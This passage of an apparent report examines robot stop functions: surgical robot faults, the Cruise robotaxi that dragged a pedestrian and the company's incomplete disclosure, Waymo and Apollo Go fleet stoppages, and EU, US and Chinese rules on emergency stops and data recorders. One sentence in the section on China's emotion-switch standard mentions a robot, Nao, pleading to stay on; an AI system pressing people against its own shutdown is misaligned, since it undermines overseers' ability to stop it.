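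A fault can also seriously disrupt an operation without directly threatening the patient. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Da Vinci 5* (2025) concerns a faulty connector on a motor that adjusts the surgeon's console. If it fails completely, the viewer, headrest, armrest and pedals stay where they are until someone replaces the motor. The FDA warns that this could delay the operation or force the team to abandon it or change technique. The system has an option to disable the adjustment, which is better than stopping the arms because a surgeon in an uncomfortable position may still be able to finish.

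### Finishing without the robot

Continuing with a faulty robot can also harm the patient. In one heart or chest operation that Alemzadeh and colleagues describe, a failed electronic component caused a non-recoverable error. The surgeon chose to have the endoscope operated by hand instead of converting. The operation ran very long, the patient lost the carbon dioxide that keeps the surgical space open, and an injury followed. The researchers blame the component, poor training and troubleshooting, and possibly the surgeon's decision.

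*When seconds matter*, a 2026 review of emergencies in robotic surgery, recommends that teams agree in advance on steps for troubleshooting and for converting promptly to surgery without the robot if an error persists, and practise them in simulations. The plan needs a limit, such as one attempt to recover and one restart, because each further attempt seems short to people absorbed in the problem. The team also needs the instruments for non-robotic surgery in the room, an assistant who can open a locked gripper, and a surgeon who still performs the operation without a robot often enough to stay in practice. The assistant should know that, according to the manual, someone must press Emergency Stop before the grip-release tool is used on a working da Vinci Si, because the instrument could move.

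The plan is harder to carry out if the surgeon is in another city, because a second surgeon who can finish the operation has to be with the patient in case the connection fails. The FDA is now considering such systems. Its 50-page draft guidance of September 2026 tells manufacturers what to submit before they can sell a surgical robot, and covers delays in the system, control of the instruments' motion, wireless technology and training, among other subjects (Kelly, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, 2026). The agency also scheduled a workshop for 2 and 3 December 2026 on robots that work autonomously or under remote control (FDA, *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities*, 2026).

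### Setting the trigger by the cost of the stop

The safe state of a machine depends on what it is doing. A factory arm is usually safe when it stands still, but a walking humanoid may fall if its power is cut, and a patient may bleed while a surgical robot is stopped. The risk of stopping also changes during an operation, since a pause is far less dangerous while the surgeon inspects an organ than while an instrument holds an artery closed.

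A simple calculation shows how this affects the trigger. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is genuine, *H* the harm that a stop would then prevent, and *C* the harm that the stop itself is expected to cause. Stopping reduces the expected harm if

*p·H > C*, or *p > C/H*

Suppose *H* is 1,000 on some scale of harm. If stopping causes harm of 1, because the instruments are not touching anything, the robot should stop when the chance that the danger is real is above 0.1 per cent. That threshold rises to 10 per cent if an instrument is holding an artery and stopping causes harm of 100. A trigger set for the first situation would stop the robot far too readily in the second.

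The numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to agree on. A robot may also be unable to detect which stage the operation has reached. But the designer still chooses a value for *C*, and copying a trigger from a factory arm sets it close to zero.

Lowering *C* is often easier than estimating it. Holding the instruments still for two seconds does little harm at most stages of an operation, so a small disagreement between sensors can justify it. Restarting the robot or removing the instruments can do much more harm, and should require stronger evidence and a decision by the surgeon. Disabling one arm instead of four also lowers *C*, as does having a team that can quickly take over by hand.

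## Robotaxis: a mistaken restart and a fleet that stood still

When a surgical robot stops, people in the room can check the patient before anyone restarts it. A robotaxi, a taxi without a driver, has no staff on board to make such a check, so its software has to determine in traffic whether to stay put or move again. Investigators have documented these stops and restarts in more public detail than those of any other kind of robot. In October 2023, a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), moved again too soon after hitting a pedestrian in San Francisco. In December 2025, cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stood still for too long during a power cut in the same city.

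Most of the evidence on the first case comes from a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose clients were Cruise and GM, wrote the report, and the consultancy Exponent wrote its engineering annex. Smith (2024) notes that the report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) merged the report's separate timelines and drew safety lessons, which Quinn Emanuel and Exponent had left out of their scope.

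### The crash, second by second

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing ahead of them against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the robotaxi's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The times below are measured from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

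| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the woman at 35 km/h without braking |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.25 s | The robotaxi's software orders braking and steering |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It starts moving again to pull over |
| 3.8 s | A wheel slips because her body is resisting the car's motion |
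| By 5 s | Remote staff are connected to the car |
| 5.8 s | The software registers a wheel problem and begins another stop |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good, having dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h |

Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her completely only if it had started braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact. That was when she landed in its lane. Koopman concludes that the car had enough time, but it would have had to react without any delay.

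The Nissan's collision gave a much earlier warning. Exponent's figure implies that the robotaxi would have stopped in time if it had braked at any point in the two seconds after that collision. Yet Exponent writes that the second collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the first, which is hard to reconcile with its calculation. The software had predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either would enter the robotaxi's path. Koopman calls such signs a red flag that the car should have acted on.

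### The wrong diagnosis

Cruise's software estimated the severity of a collision and then chose how the car would stop. In an emergency stop, the car stayed where it was. In an "outermost lane stop", it pulled over to reach its minimum-risk condition, which for a robotaxi usually means standing still away from moving traffic. The software classified this collision as a side impact and chose the outermost lane stop.

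The software located the impact using the positions it had tracked just beforehand. The car's body hid most of the woman from its lidar sensors. Only her raised leg was in view, bent outwards towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it.

A map error then made things worse. The car was already in the outermost lane and had no need to pull over, but the map mislabelled the edge of that lane. With a correct map, the car might have stayed still despite the wrong diagnosis.

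Before the car moved again, it already had several pieces of evidence that the collision was not a side impact. It had braked because something was directly in front of it, and its anti-lock brakes had reacted when the front wheel ran over the pedestrian. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs from the collision until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. It had also tracked her a few metres away until moments before the impact, and a person who disappears from tracking at that distance is probably still close by.

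Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so a calculation of dangerous failures per hour, like the one for a stop button, would not have captured this event. The car's failure to recognize the pedestrian did not affect its response after the crash, because the software treated anything the car hit, other than a vehicle, as a possible person. The design therefore allowed the car to drive on after hitting what might be a person, provided the impact seemed to be on the side.

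### Why the car should have stayed where it was

The car stood still for only 0.05 seconds, and nobody had to clear the stop before the car moved again. ISO's rules for machinery, which do not govern cars, would have required an automatic stop like this one to last until it was safe to restart.

Staying put would have blocked one lane of a city street at night, with some risk of another vehicle hitting the car. Moving could drag a person, which is so much worse that the car should move only if it is almost certain that nobody is underneath. That certainty is impossible when the car has just hit a possible pedestrian and lost track of her. Exponent writes that an attentive human driver would have stopped to investigate.

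Cruise's remote assistance staff, contractors in Arizona, were connected within five seconds of the impact, about three seconds after the car first stopped. By then it was already dragging the woman. According to notes from an internal Cruise interview, one operator saw her flung onto the bonnet and could "see and hear the bumps". Quinn Emanuel could not interview the operators to confirm this.

Koopman argues that the car should have waited for these people, and suggests that public anger over stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to clear the road quickly. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) says that a safety driver in the car could also have prevented the dragging. Remote staff can make mistakes too. Cruise's remote centre reported a "minor collision", and the company did not raise the crash to its highest severity level until 11:31 p.m. But deciding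 only whether the car could safely move would have been simpler than rating the whole crash, and an operator with any doubt could have kept the car still.

A monitor designed for a different purpose eventually stopped the car. Cruise ranked faults in five "degraded states", each with its own response.

| State | Condition | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless fault | Keeps working until the end of its shift |
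| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip under stricter limits and returns to the depot |
| 3 | Fault that threatens its ability to drive | Pulls over at a safe place and parks |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually and steers out of places such as intersections |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

The woman's legs were making one wheel turn differently from the others, and the software treated this as a fault in the car. Exponent describes the resulting stop as immediate, but Koopman points out that this stop mode only slows the car gradually. The car took another three seconds to stop. Without this accidental detection, it could have continued for up to 30 metres.

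### What Cruise left out

By the morning of 3 October, more than 100 Cruise employees had heard about the dragging. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, emailed Cruise to ask what the car had done after the impact and whether its software or remote staff could tell that someone was trapped. In a preparatory meeting, Cruise's staff called the second movement the "biggest issue".

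They then relied on a 45-second video to disclose the dragging. An engineer played it to NHTSA over a home internet connection that kept freezing, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Connection problems also affected the meeting with the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. Later that day the video played properly for San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials, who immediately asked about the car's movement. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency.

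Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging. The third, a month after the crash, included it. The company kept telling journalists that the car had stopped completely right after the impact, even when its communications staff knew this was wrong.

Quinn Emanuel found poor leadership and bad judgment but no proof that anyone intended to mislead the regulators. The firm interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors but no regulators, so its conclusion about intent rests mainly on one side's account. Koopman recommends reading both firms' reports as the version of events most favourable to Cruise.

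The omission mattered for safety, whether or not it was deliberate. On 3 October, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix. The chief executive and the chief operating officer decided against it, and the chief executive reportedly called the crash an "edge case". Other cars with the same flaw stayed on the road for another three weeks, while the regulators who could have stopped them lacked a full account of what had happened.

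### Who may clear a stop for a whole fleet

On 24 October 2023 the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for carrying the public. Its order said that the pull-over might have caused further injury and that hiding it had hindered the agency's assessment of the cars' safety.

The suspension worked much like a latch on the entire fleet. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date, and the agency would lift the suspension only once Cruise had met its requirements, according to GM Authority (2023). Cruise could still test with a safety driver, which left room for a gradual return. When it released the report, Cruise explained that it had first paused its driverless cars in every city and later stopped supervised and manual driving as well.

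In November the company recalled the driving software in 950 cars. It said that with the update, the car "would have remained stationary" on 2 October. Any acceptable fix has to prevent the car from moving in that situation, but that is only one crash. A thorough check would also vary where the person is lying, how much of the body the sensors can see, and whether the map is correct. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the agency's investigation, quotes Cruise's statement but mentions no test by the agency.

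Cruise never resumed driverless service. By August 2024 it had a supervised test fleet, and it issued another recall because its software could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind. *Safety Recall NHTSA · 24E067000* (2024) states that Cruise had updated the supervised cars and would repair the driverless ones before they returned to service. This second defect could cause false stops, and it shows why a return in stages is useful, since a safety driver can override unexpected braking and report it. By January 2025 Cruise had ceased operations, and none of its driving software was in use on public roads.

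Cruise's handling of the crash had damaged the company well before then. Eleven employees involved in briefing regulators left, the chief executive resigned, and Cruise cut its workforce by 24 per cent. It offered 75,000 dollars to settle a case in which the California Public Utilities Commission accused it of withholding information. Koopman argues that the failure to disclose the dragging, more than the crash itself, forced Cruise to shut down its operations. The DMV's order partly supports this, but it also cited the danger to the public, and prompt disclosure would not have fixed the defect.

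### Seven thousand dark traffic lights

A robotaxi that waits for remote confirmation avoids Cruise's mistake, as long as someone answers. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and turned off traffic lights at major intersections. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several Waymo cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

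Waymo (2025) programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. A car may also request human confirmation before it crosses. According to a news report carried by LexisNexis, "fleet response" agents handle these requests. Waymo introduced the checks early in its deployment "out of an abundance of caution", according to IoT Insider.

That day the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they also sent so many requests at once that the agents fell behind. Cars waiting for an answer added to congestion already so bad that police had to direct traffic.

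Waymo published the number of signals crossed, but not the number of requests, how long the cars waited or how many of them blocked a road, so it is impossible to calculate how often the checks caused a harmful delay. Even if only one crossing in a hundred had involved a long wait, there would have been about 70 long waits, and a single waiting car can block a junction.

### How cautious stops add up

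Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, each with a 1 per cent chance of requesting help in any minute. On average, ten requests arrive per minute. Ten agents who each need 30 seconds per request can answer 20 a minute. If the cars need help independently, the number of requests will exceed 20 in fewer than two of every thousand minutes, so ten agents seem more than enough.

A power cut makes many cars need help at the same time for the same reason. Suppose, for illustration, that requests rise to 30 a minute and only 20 a minute can be answered. The backlog then grows by ten cars every minute. After 15 minutes, 150 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait seven and a half minutes for an answer. Even if requests then return to a normal rate of ten a minute, clearing the backlog takes another 15 minutes. The real situation can be worse because stopped cars block others, which may then need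 help too.

When a whole district loses its traffic lights, many robotaxis can need remote assistance at once, just as one power surge can make two stop circuits fail together. Staffing for an average day is of little use then, so an operator should test its remote assistance against a citywide event as well as a normal day's requests.

Hiring enough agents for the worst hour of the year would be expensive, and most of them would usually have nothing to do. Many of the requests also involve the same fact, that the traffic lights are out across the area. A fleet could receive this information once instead of having agents confirm it for each car. The cars would still have to check every junction for pedestrians and cross traffic.

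During the outage, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. Smart Cities Dive reports that it then began a fleet-wide update to give the cars more information about regional power cuts. If the cars request fewer checks, they should block fewer streets, but each check that Waymo removes could also have caught a real danger. The company would need to monitor near misses at dark junctions as well as waiting times to know whether the change was worthwhile.

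The order in which cars move also matters. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in images from that Saturday. He wrote on the website of Stanford CIS, a law school centre, that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent. An agent who answers requests in order of arrival may release a car that cannot move because the one in front is still waiting to be released.

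### A hundred cars in Wuhan

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped on the roads of Wuhan. Caixin Global (2026) reports that the first cars stalled at 8:57 p.m. and that Apollo Go had over 1,000 cars in the city, so the outage may have affected about a tenth of the fleet. Police blamed a "system failure", and the cause was still under investigation when GDN Online reported the outage the next day.

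Caixin Global says the suspected failure triggered safety stops. If so, the individual cars may have worked as designed. But Gioino (2026) reports that the stops left passengers on overpasses and elevated roads, some for up to two hours. In City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, a passenger named Lu says large trucks were speeding past on both sides of the car. Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to get out.

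Police reported no injuries. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of stopped cars that other vehicles had hit from behind, so the lack of injuries may have been partly luck. A car stopped in a fast lane is hardly in a minimum-risk condition. Cruise's scheme had the car leave traffic if it still could, and stop in its lane only if the main driving system failed completely. A car that loses only its connection to a central service may also be able to leave traffic.

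Passengers also had trouble getting help. Lu's repeated calls through the car's screen were cut off automatically, and he eventually got through on a separate customer service number. It is unclear whether the failure or the number of callers was responsible. Either way, passengers need a way to reach someone that works when the service's main system fails, and they need to know before the trip when it is safe to leave the car. Gioino reports that a few weeks later Beijing imposed a suspension aimed at new autonomous vehicles.

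### Stopping before the trouble starts

By August 2026 Waymo had deployed cars in 15 US cities, and the cars kept meeting situations they were not prepared for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). On 4 July dozens of them got stuck in heavy San Francisco traffic after a fireworks display. Some ran out of charge and blocked the road (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*), and some needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*.

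The date of a fireworks display is known in advance, unlike that of a power cut, so Waymo could have sent fewer cars to the area or required them to arrive with more charge. Cars that need charging have to leave while the roads are still clear, because they cannot reach a charger once they are stuck in a jam.

Waymo took more precautions before the floods of 18 November 2026. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that the company tracked the storm, reduced its fleet in advance and paused the service at around 11 a.m. One car still blocked a flooded intersection and another broke down elsewhere. The smaller fleet probably limited the disruption, though we can't tell by how much from a single storm. An early pause lets most cars stop at a depot, where they don't block traffic or need an agent's help.

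## What the law requires of a stop function

California could take Cruise's robotaxis off the road because the company needed state permits to run them, but a company generally needs no such permit to put a humanoid in a warehouse. The law affects the humanoid's stop function mainly through rules on how manufacturers design machines and how employers protect their staff, and these rules differ considerably between Europe, the United States and China. Some of the most prominent mentions of robot off switches are in recommendations or drafts, which nobody has to follow.

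### Kill switches as a recommendation

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) is a resolution that asked the European Commission to propose legislation on robots. An annex includes a model "licence" that advises designers to build in "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" as far as reasonable design objectives allow. Members adopted the resolution by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to Parliament's summary, but a resolution of this kind cannot bind manufacturers. Parliament also described the accompanying code of conduct for engineers as voluntary.

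The advice on kill switches is also too vague to test a robot against, because it does not specify how quickly the robot must stop, whether the stop latches or who may clear it. Parliament was more specific about records, and wanted advanced robots to carry a "black box" that records everything they do, including the logic behind their decisions. European law will soon require a much narrower version of this recording.

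### Which robots the Machinery Regulation covers

The European Union's binding rules on emergency stops are in *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. Dealers may keep selling robots that entered the European market under the directive before that date.

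The definition of machinery covers a factory arm, Spot, Digit and a dancing restaurant robot. It also covers a machine that lacks only the software for its intended application, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the rules by selling a humanoid without that software.

The regulation does not apply to motor vehicles covered by the EU's vehicle-approval rules, including robotaxis built as ordinary cars. It also excludes military and police machines, and machines specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories. A humanoid on general sale would probably not qualify for the research exception just because a university bought it.

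Another exception covers household appliances for domestic use that already fall under the EU's rules for electrical or radio equipment. A robot vacuum cleaner is an obvious example, but it is less clear whether a humanoid that folds laundry counts as one of these appliances. If it does, the detailed emergency stop rules would not apply in the home, where the robot is most likely to meet children and pets.

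EU law regulates surgical robots primarily as medical devices. They must also meet the EU's machinery requirements, but only where those are more specific than the requirements in medical-device law.

### The button on a robot that can fall

The European Union requires manufacturers to fit machines with at least one emergency stop, unless the stop would not reduce the risk or the machine is hand-held or hand-guided. Most of the detailed requirements, including the one for a latch, match ISO 13850.

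The regulation requires an emergency stop to end the dangerous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks" and, where necessary, to trigger protective movements or allow someone to trigger them. It does not prescribe a Stop Category, so a humanoid that puts its foot down, lowers itself and then cuts its power could meet this requirement. AgiBot's X2 would have more difficulty, because its emergency stop makes it collapse. The controls must also be easy to identify, see and reach, and a combination of three ordinary gamepad buttons hardly fits that description.

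A manufacturer may depart from a standard if it can show that its own solution meets the legal requirements. Following a standard that the EU has officially recognized for the purpose is easier, because authorities then presume that the product complies. A humanoid's manufacturer may therefore be able to lawfully keep the motors on during an emergency stop, but it would have to prove that this is safe.

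After a normal stop, the machine must cut the power to its motors. If the power has to stay on for operational reasons, the machine must monitor and maintain the stop. The G1's balanced stand in the Siemens cell fits this second case, at least when the robot is only pausing.

### Walking and driving

The regulation's section on stopping, which includes the emergency stop, "does not apply to the travelling function". Read literally, its emergency stop rules cover a humanoid's arms but not its walking, which falls under separate rules for moving machines. In practice a single button should stop both, since a person in danger cannot be expected to know which rules apply.

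The rules for travel are stricter in one way. Remote-controlled machines must stop automatically and immediately in four situations:

1. The driver loses control.
2. The machine receives a stop signal.
3. It detects a fault in a safety-related part.
4. It receives no validation signal within a specified time.

The fourth is a legal requirement for a heartbeat. The regulation sets no maximum timeout, so the manufacturer has to justify its choice in the risk assessment. A manufacturer could not justify the 18-hour timeout that Spot's software permits.

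A requirement to stop "immediately" is a problem for a two-legged robot, which may need another step before it can stand still. Under a general clause, a manufacturer that cannot fully meet a requirement with current technology must come as close to it as possible. This leaves room for a controlled stop, although manufacturers and authorities may disagree about how long it can take.

An autonomous mobile machine must either work in a zone enclosed by guards or sensors, or detect people, animals and obstacles that could create a danger. The risk assessment may require both. With Digit 5, Agility would switch from enclosing the robot's work zone to having the robot detect these hazards itself.

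### Who may restart the machine

European Union law generally allows a machine to restart after any stoppage only if someone deliberately operates a control. However, a machine in automatic mode may restart by itself if this does not create a dangerous situation, so a robot that pauses for a passer-by can continue once the person has gone. After an emergency stop, someone must first release the emergency stop device, but the provisions on starting and stopping do not require whoever releases it to find out why the machine stopped.

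Where relevant, autonomous mobile machines must have a supervisory function that sends information and alerts to a remote supervisor. The function must allow the supervisor only to stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. These actions must be possible only while the supervisor can see the machine's working area, directly or through cameras, and the machine's protective devices are working. The machine must not operate if the supervisory function is switched off.

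Taken literally, the visibility condition would also block a remote stop when a camera failed. This is almost certainly unintended, and a sensible design would apply the condition only to starting and moving. The rule also sets no limit on how many machines one supervisor may watch, so a warehouse with 150 robots and one supervisor could develop the same kind of backlog as Waymo did during the power cut.

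### Settings, software and records

Several requirements address ways software can disable a stop without anyone touching the button. The manufacturer must define the limits of each safety function in its risk assessment. Neither the operators nor the machine may then change settings in a way that could create danger, even while the machine is learning. This would rule out lengthening a heartbeat timeout to avoid nuisance trips if the longer timeout were dangerous. It also restricts stop monitors that adjust themselves after every task.

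The machine must protect its safety-critical software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption, show which safety software it is running, and collect evidence of any change to its software or configuration. On a robot like Spot, this evidence could show that a program had replaced the list of endpoints before an accident.

The regulation requires two kinds of records:

| Record | Which machines | Kept for |
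|---|---|---|
| Interventions, and versions of safety software uploaded after sale | All machines with such software | Five years after the upload |
| Data on safety-related decisions by software | Machines with "self-evolving" behaviour that operate with some autonomy | One year after collection |

The second record could help explain why a detection system failed to stop a robot in front of a person. But the law requires both records exclusively to show a national authority, at its reasoned request, that the machine complies. These requirements do not entitle an injured worker, or an employer investigating an unexplained stop, to the data, so buyers should secure access in the purchase contract. The one-year retention period is also short, since an investigation or lawsuit may begin later.

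In CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (January 2026), industry groups asked the Commission to postpone the rules on corruption and the five-year log. They argued that the requirements were unclear and that the relevant standards would not arrive until late 2026, too late to redesign products. The complaint about timing is reasonable, but a delay would prolong the period in which a robot can lawfully keep no record of changes to its stop settings. The version of the regulation in force at the end of May 2026 still set January 2027 as the date for both requirements.

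### When an outside body must check the stop

For most robots, EU law lets the manufacturer assess compliance itself and attach the CE mark to declare that the robot complies. An outside body must take part in the assessment if a safety function relies on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour".

The regulation does not define that phrase. A monitor that retrains its final layer after each attempt, like the one Jadhav and colleagues built, clearly qualifies. The monitor Sun and colleagues trained for the G1 stays fixed after training, so a manufacturer could argue that it doesn't evolve. Either monitor could miss an unfamiliar danger. If authorities accept the manufacturer's argument, many AI systems that decide when a robot stops could reach the market without an outside check.

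### The AI Act's stop button

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The people assigned to oversee such a system must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. For a humanoid or a surgical robot, "safe state" is a better goal than "power off" because the designer has to decide what the machine should do after the stop. The article does not define the safe state for any particular machine.

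Article 14 of the AI Act will not apply directly to most robots. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adopted in July, kept the article's wording but changed which products it covers and when it applies. Robots that count as machinery no longer fall directly under the AI Act's requirements for high-risk products. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

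The additions must reflect the AI Act's rules on oversight, automatic logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Incident reporting could be the most useful of these for stop functions, because a manufacturer that has to report a serious incident has less freedom to treat it as an isolated case, as Cruise's chief executive reportedly did. How much will change depends on the Commission's text. Until the new requirements apply, a humanoid's emergency stop has to meet the existing machinery rules, but not a separate AI rule.

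| AI system | Does Article 14 apply directly? | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component of a factory robot or humanoid that counts as machinery | No, equivalent machinery rules are to follow | By 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk AI in a medical device, such as a surgical robot | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk AI in a robotaxi under vehicle-approval rules | No | None set for Article 14 |
| AI for a listed high-risk use, such as evaluating workers | Yes | 2 December 2027 |

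The last row can also apply to a robot. A humanoid that rates warehouse workers' performance might come under Article 14 for that function, although its arms and legs fall under the machinery rules. Systems on the market before these dates generally need to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, so older surgical robots may stay outside the new rules for years.

### Duties and choices in the United States

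In the United States, the main duty falls on employers. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires them to keep workplaces free from recognized hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA, which enforces the act, has mostly relied on its general machine rules for robots. Under its lockout rule, before a machine restarts after maintenance, the worker who attached a lock to the power switch must normally be the one to remove it. The rule does not cover an ordinary reset after someone presses the emergency stop.

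The detailed requirements for robots are in voluntary standards, such as R15.06 for industrial robots and R15.08 for mobile ones. Ignoring them does not by itself violate federal workplace law, though inspectors can use a standard as evidence that an industry recognizes a hazard. Customers can also make compliance a condition of purchase. Robotaxis and surgical robots have their own regulators, but the developer of a warehouse humanoid is largely free to decide whether to have its stop function certified.

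Figure AI, a Californian developer of humanoids, has this choice, and its former head of product safety, Robert Gruendel, has sued it. He accuses the company of dismissing several of his safety concerns because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly. He filed the complaint in a federal court in Northern California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). Ngo (2025), in *Engineer says he was fired*, notes that investors had valued Figure at 39 billion dollars two months earlier.

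*Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a summary of the complaint by the French law firm DDG, lists Gruendel's main allegations. Impact tests showed that the F.02 robot could exert far more force than it takes to fracture an adult's skull. A robot struck a refrigerator and narrowly missed an employee, and Figure had no formal system for reporting such near misses. Figure also removed a safety feature for the sake of appearance without the safety team's approval. Gruendel urged Figure to maintain a certified emergency stop and warned that it had discontinued its safety certification efforts. Figure dismissed him on 2 September 2025, a few days after his most detailed warnings.

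Figure denies the claims. It says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and will fight the case, according to The Rundown Robotics. According to the complaint, he was told at the time that the reason was a "change in direction". That discrepancy may matter in court, but it doesn't show which explanation is true, and the reports from the week of the filing contain only the two sides' claims.

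Gruendel is suing Figure under California laws that protect employees who raise concerns. One of these laws presumes retaliation when an employer dismisses someone within 90 days of a complaint, though the employer can rebut that presumption. The court could therefore rule for either side without deciding whether his technical warnings were right, whether the stop was defective, or whether Figure's robots were safe.

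A certificate shows that someone outside the company has checked whether the stop works, which matters most when the safety team and the executives disagree. It would not have reduced the force of the robot's blows. European law does not always require an outside check either, but it does require machinery to have an emergency stop, so a manufacturer there that goes without the certificate must still meet the underlying requirements.

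### China's switch for emotions

China plans to add to its first six national standards for humanoids, which take effect in April 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed an ethics standard on 2 December 2026 as one of nine further mandatory standards. The public can comment from 3 to 9 December.

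The ethics standard is for robots that work closely with people, for example in home care, childcare and public services. It would forbid them to encourage emotional dependence and would require a one-click switch for their emotional mode. This switch turns off emotional interaction but is not an emergency stop, because the robot can still walk into someone or swing an arm.

The emotion switch could still make it easier to stop a robot, because a robot with its emotional mode off should not plead to stay on the way Nao did. But someone would have to turn that mode off beforehand. A frightened carer might also mistake the emotion switch for the emergency stop, so the two controls should look different and sit well apart.

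The other eight planned standards include ones on mechanical and electrical safety, data recording and the management of the whole machine. Any mandatory rules on emergency stops or stop records are more likely to appear in these than in the ethics standard. The ethics standard would add a tamper-proof identifier for each robot, so that investigators can trace an ethics incident to the people responsible. UBTECH, Unitree and AgiBot are helping to draft it. They know how their robots work, but they also have an interest in rules that their existing products can meet.

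### Who has to do what

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Who must provide a stop | Who must keep records | Who decides on restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament resolution, 2017 | Recommendation | Nobody; designers are advised to include kill switches | Nobody; Parliament wanted a "black box" in advanced robots | Not addressed |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Binding, applies from 20 January 2027 | Manufacturer | Manufacturer must build in the required logs | Operator or remote supervisor; the machine itself in automatic mode if this is safe |
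| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding, high-risk rules apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | Provider of the high-risk AI system | Provider and user of the system, under other articles | Not specified |
| US workplace law | Binding | Employer must control recognized hazards; voluntary standards describe the stop | Most employers must record serious injuries; no general duty to keep robot data | Employer; after lockout, normally the worker who attached the lock |
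| Chinese ethics standard | Proposed | Covers a switch for emotional mode, not an emergency stop | Robot would carry a traceable identifier; a separate planned standard covers data recording | No reported requirement |

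## Finding the cause and returning a robot to service

Anyone who wants to know why a robot stopped needs a record of what it sensed, decided and did in the seconds beforehand. Large aircraft have carried flight data recorders for this purpose since 1958. The roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed an equivalent for robots in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017). They call it "ethical" because they consider it irresponsible to run a robot among people without one.

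### What the ethical black box stores

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) contains a draft standard for a robot's data recorder. One record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and the person responsible for it. Another gives the number of stored records and the dates of the oldest and newest. All the others hold operating data, such as the commanded and actual position of each motor, battery level, sensor readings, camera images, sound, users' commands, Wi-Fi status, and the robot's decisions with the reasons for them. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest.

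Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect how the robot behaves. Each record of operating data carries the time on both the recorder's clock and the robot's, because the two may differ. Each record also has a checksum, a number calculated from its contents that reveals accidental corruption. Someone who altered a record could recalculate the simple type of checksum specified in the draft, so evidence for a court would also need a digital signature.

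The draft has no field for an emergency stop or for what triggered a protective stop. A manufacturer can put this information in a field reserved for its own use, but every field about the robot's sensors, movements and decisions is optional. A recorder could therefore comply with the draft without showing why the robot stopped.

The suggested recording rate is also too low for investigating stops. By default the recorder saves motor positions and short-range sensor readings every two seconds, and camera images every ten. The Cruise robotaxi stood still for only 0.05 seconds before it moved again, and a recorder saving readings every two seconds would have had a one-in-forty chance of recording that pause.

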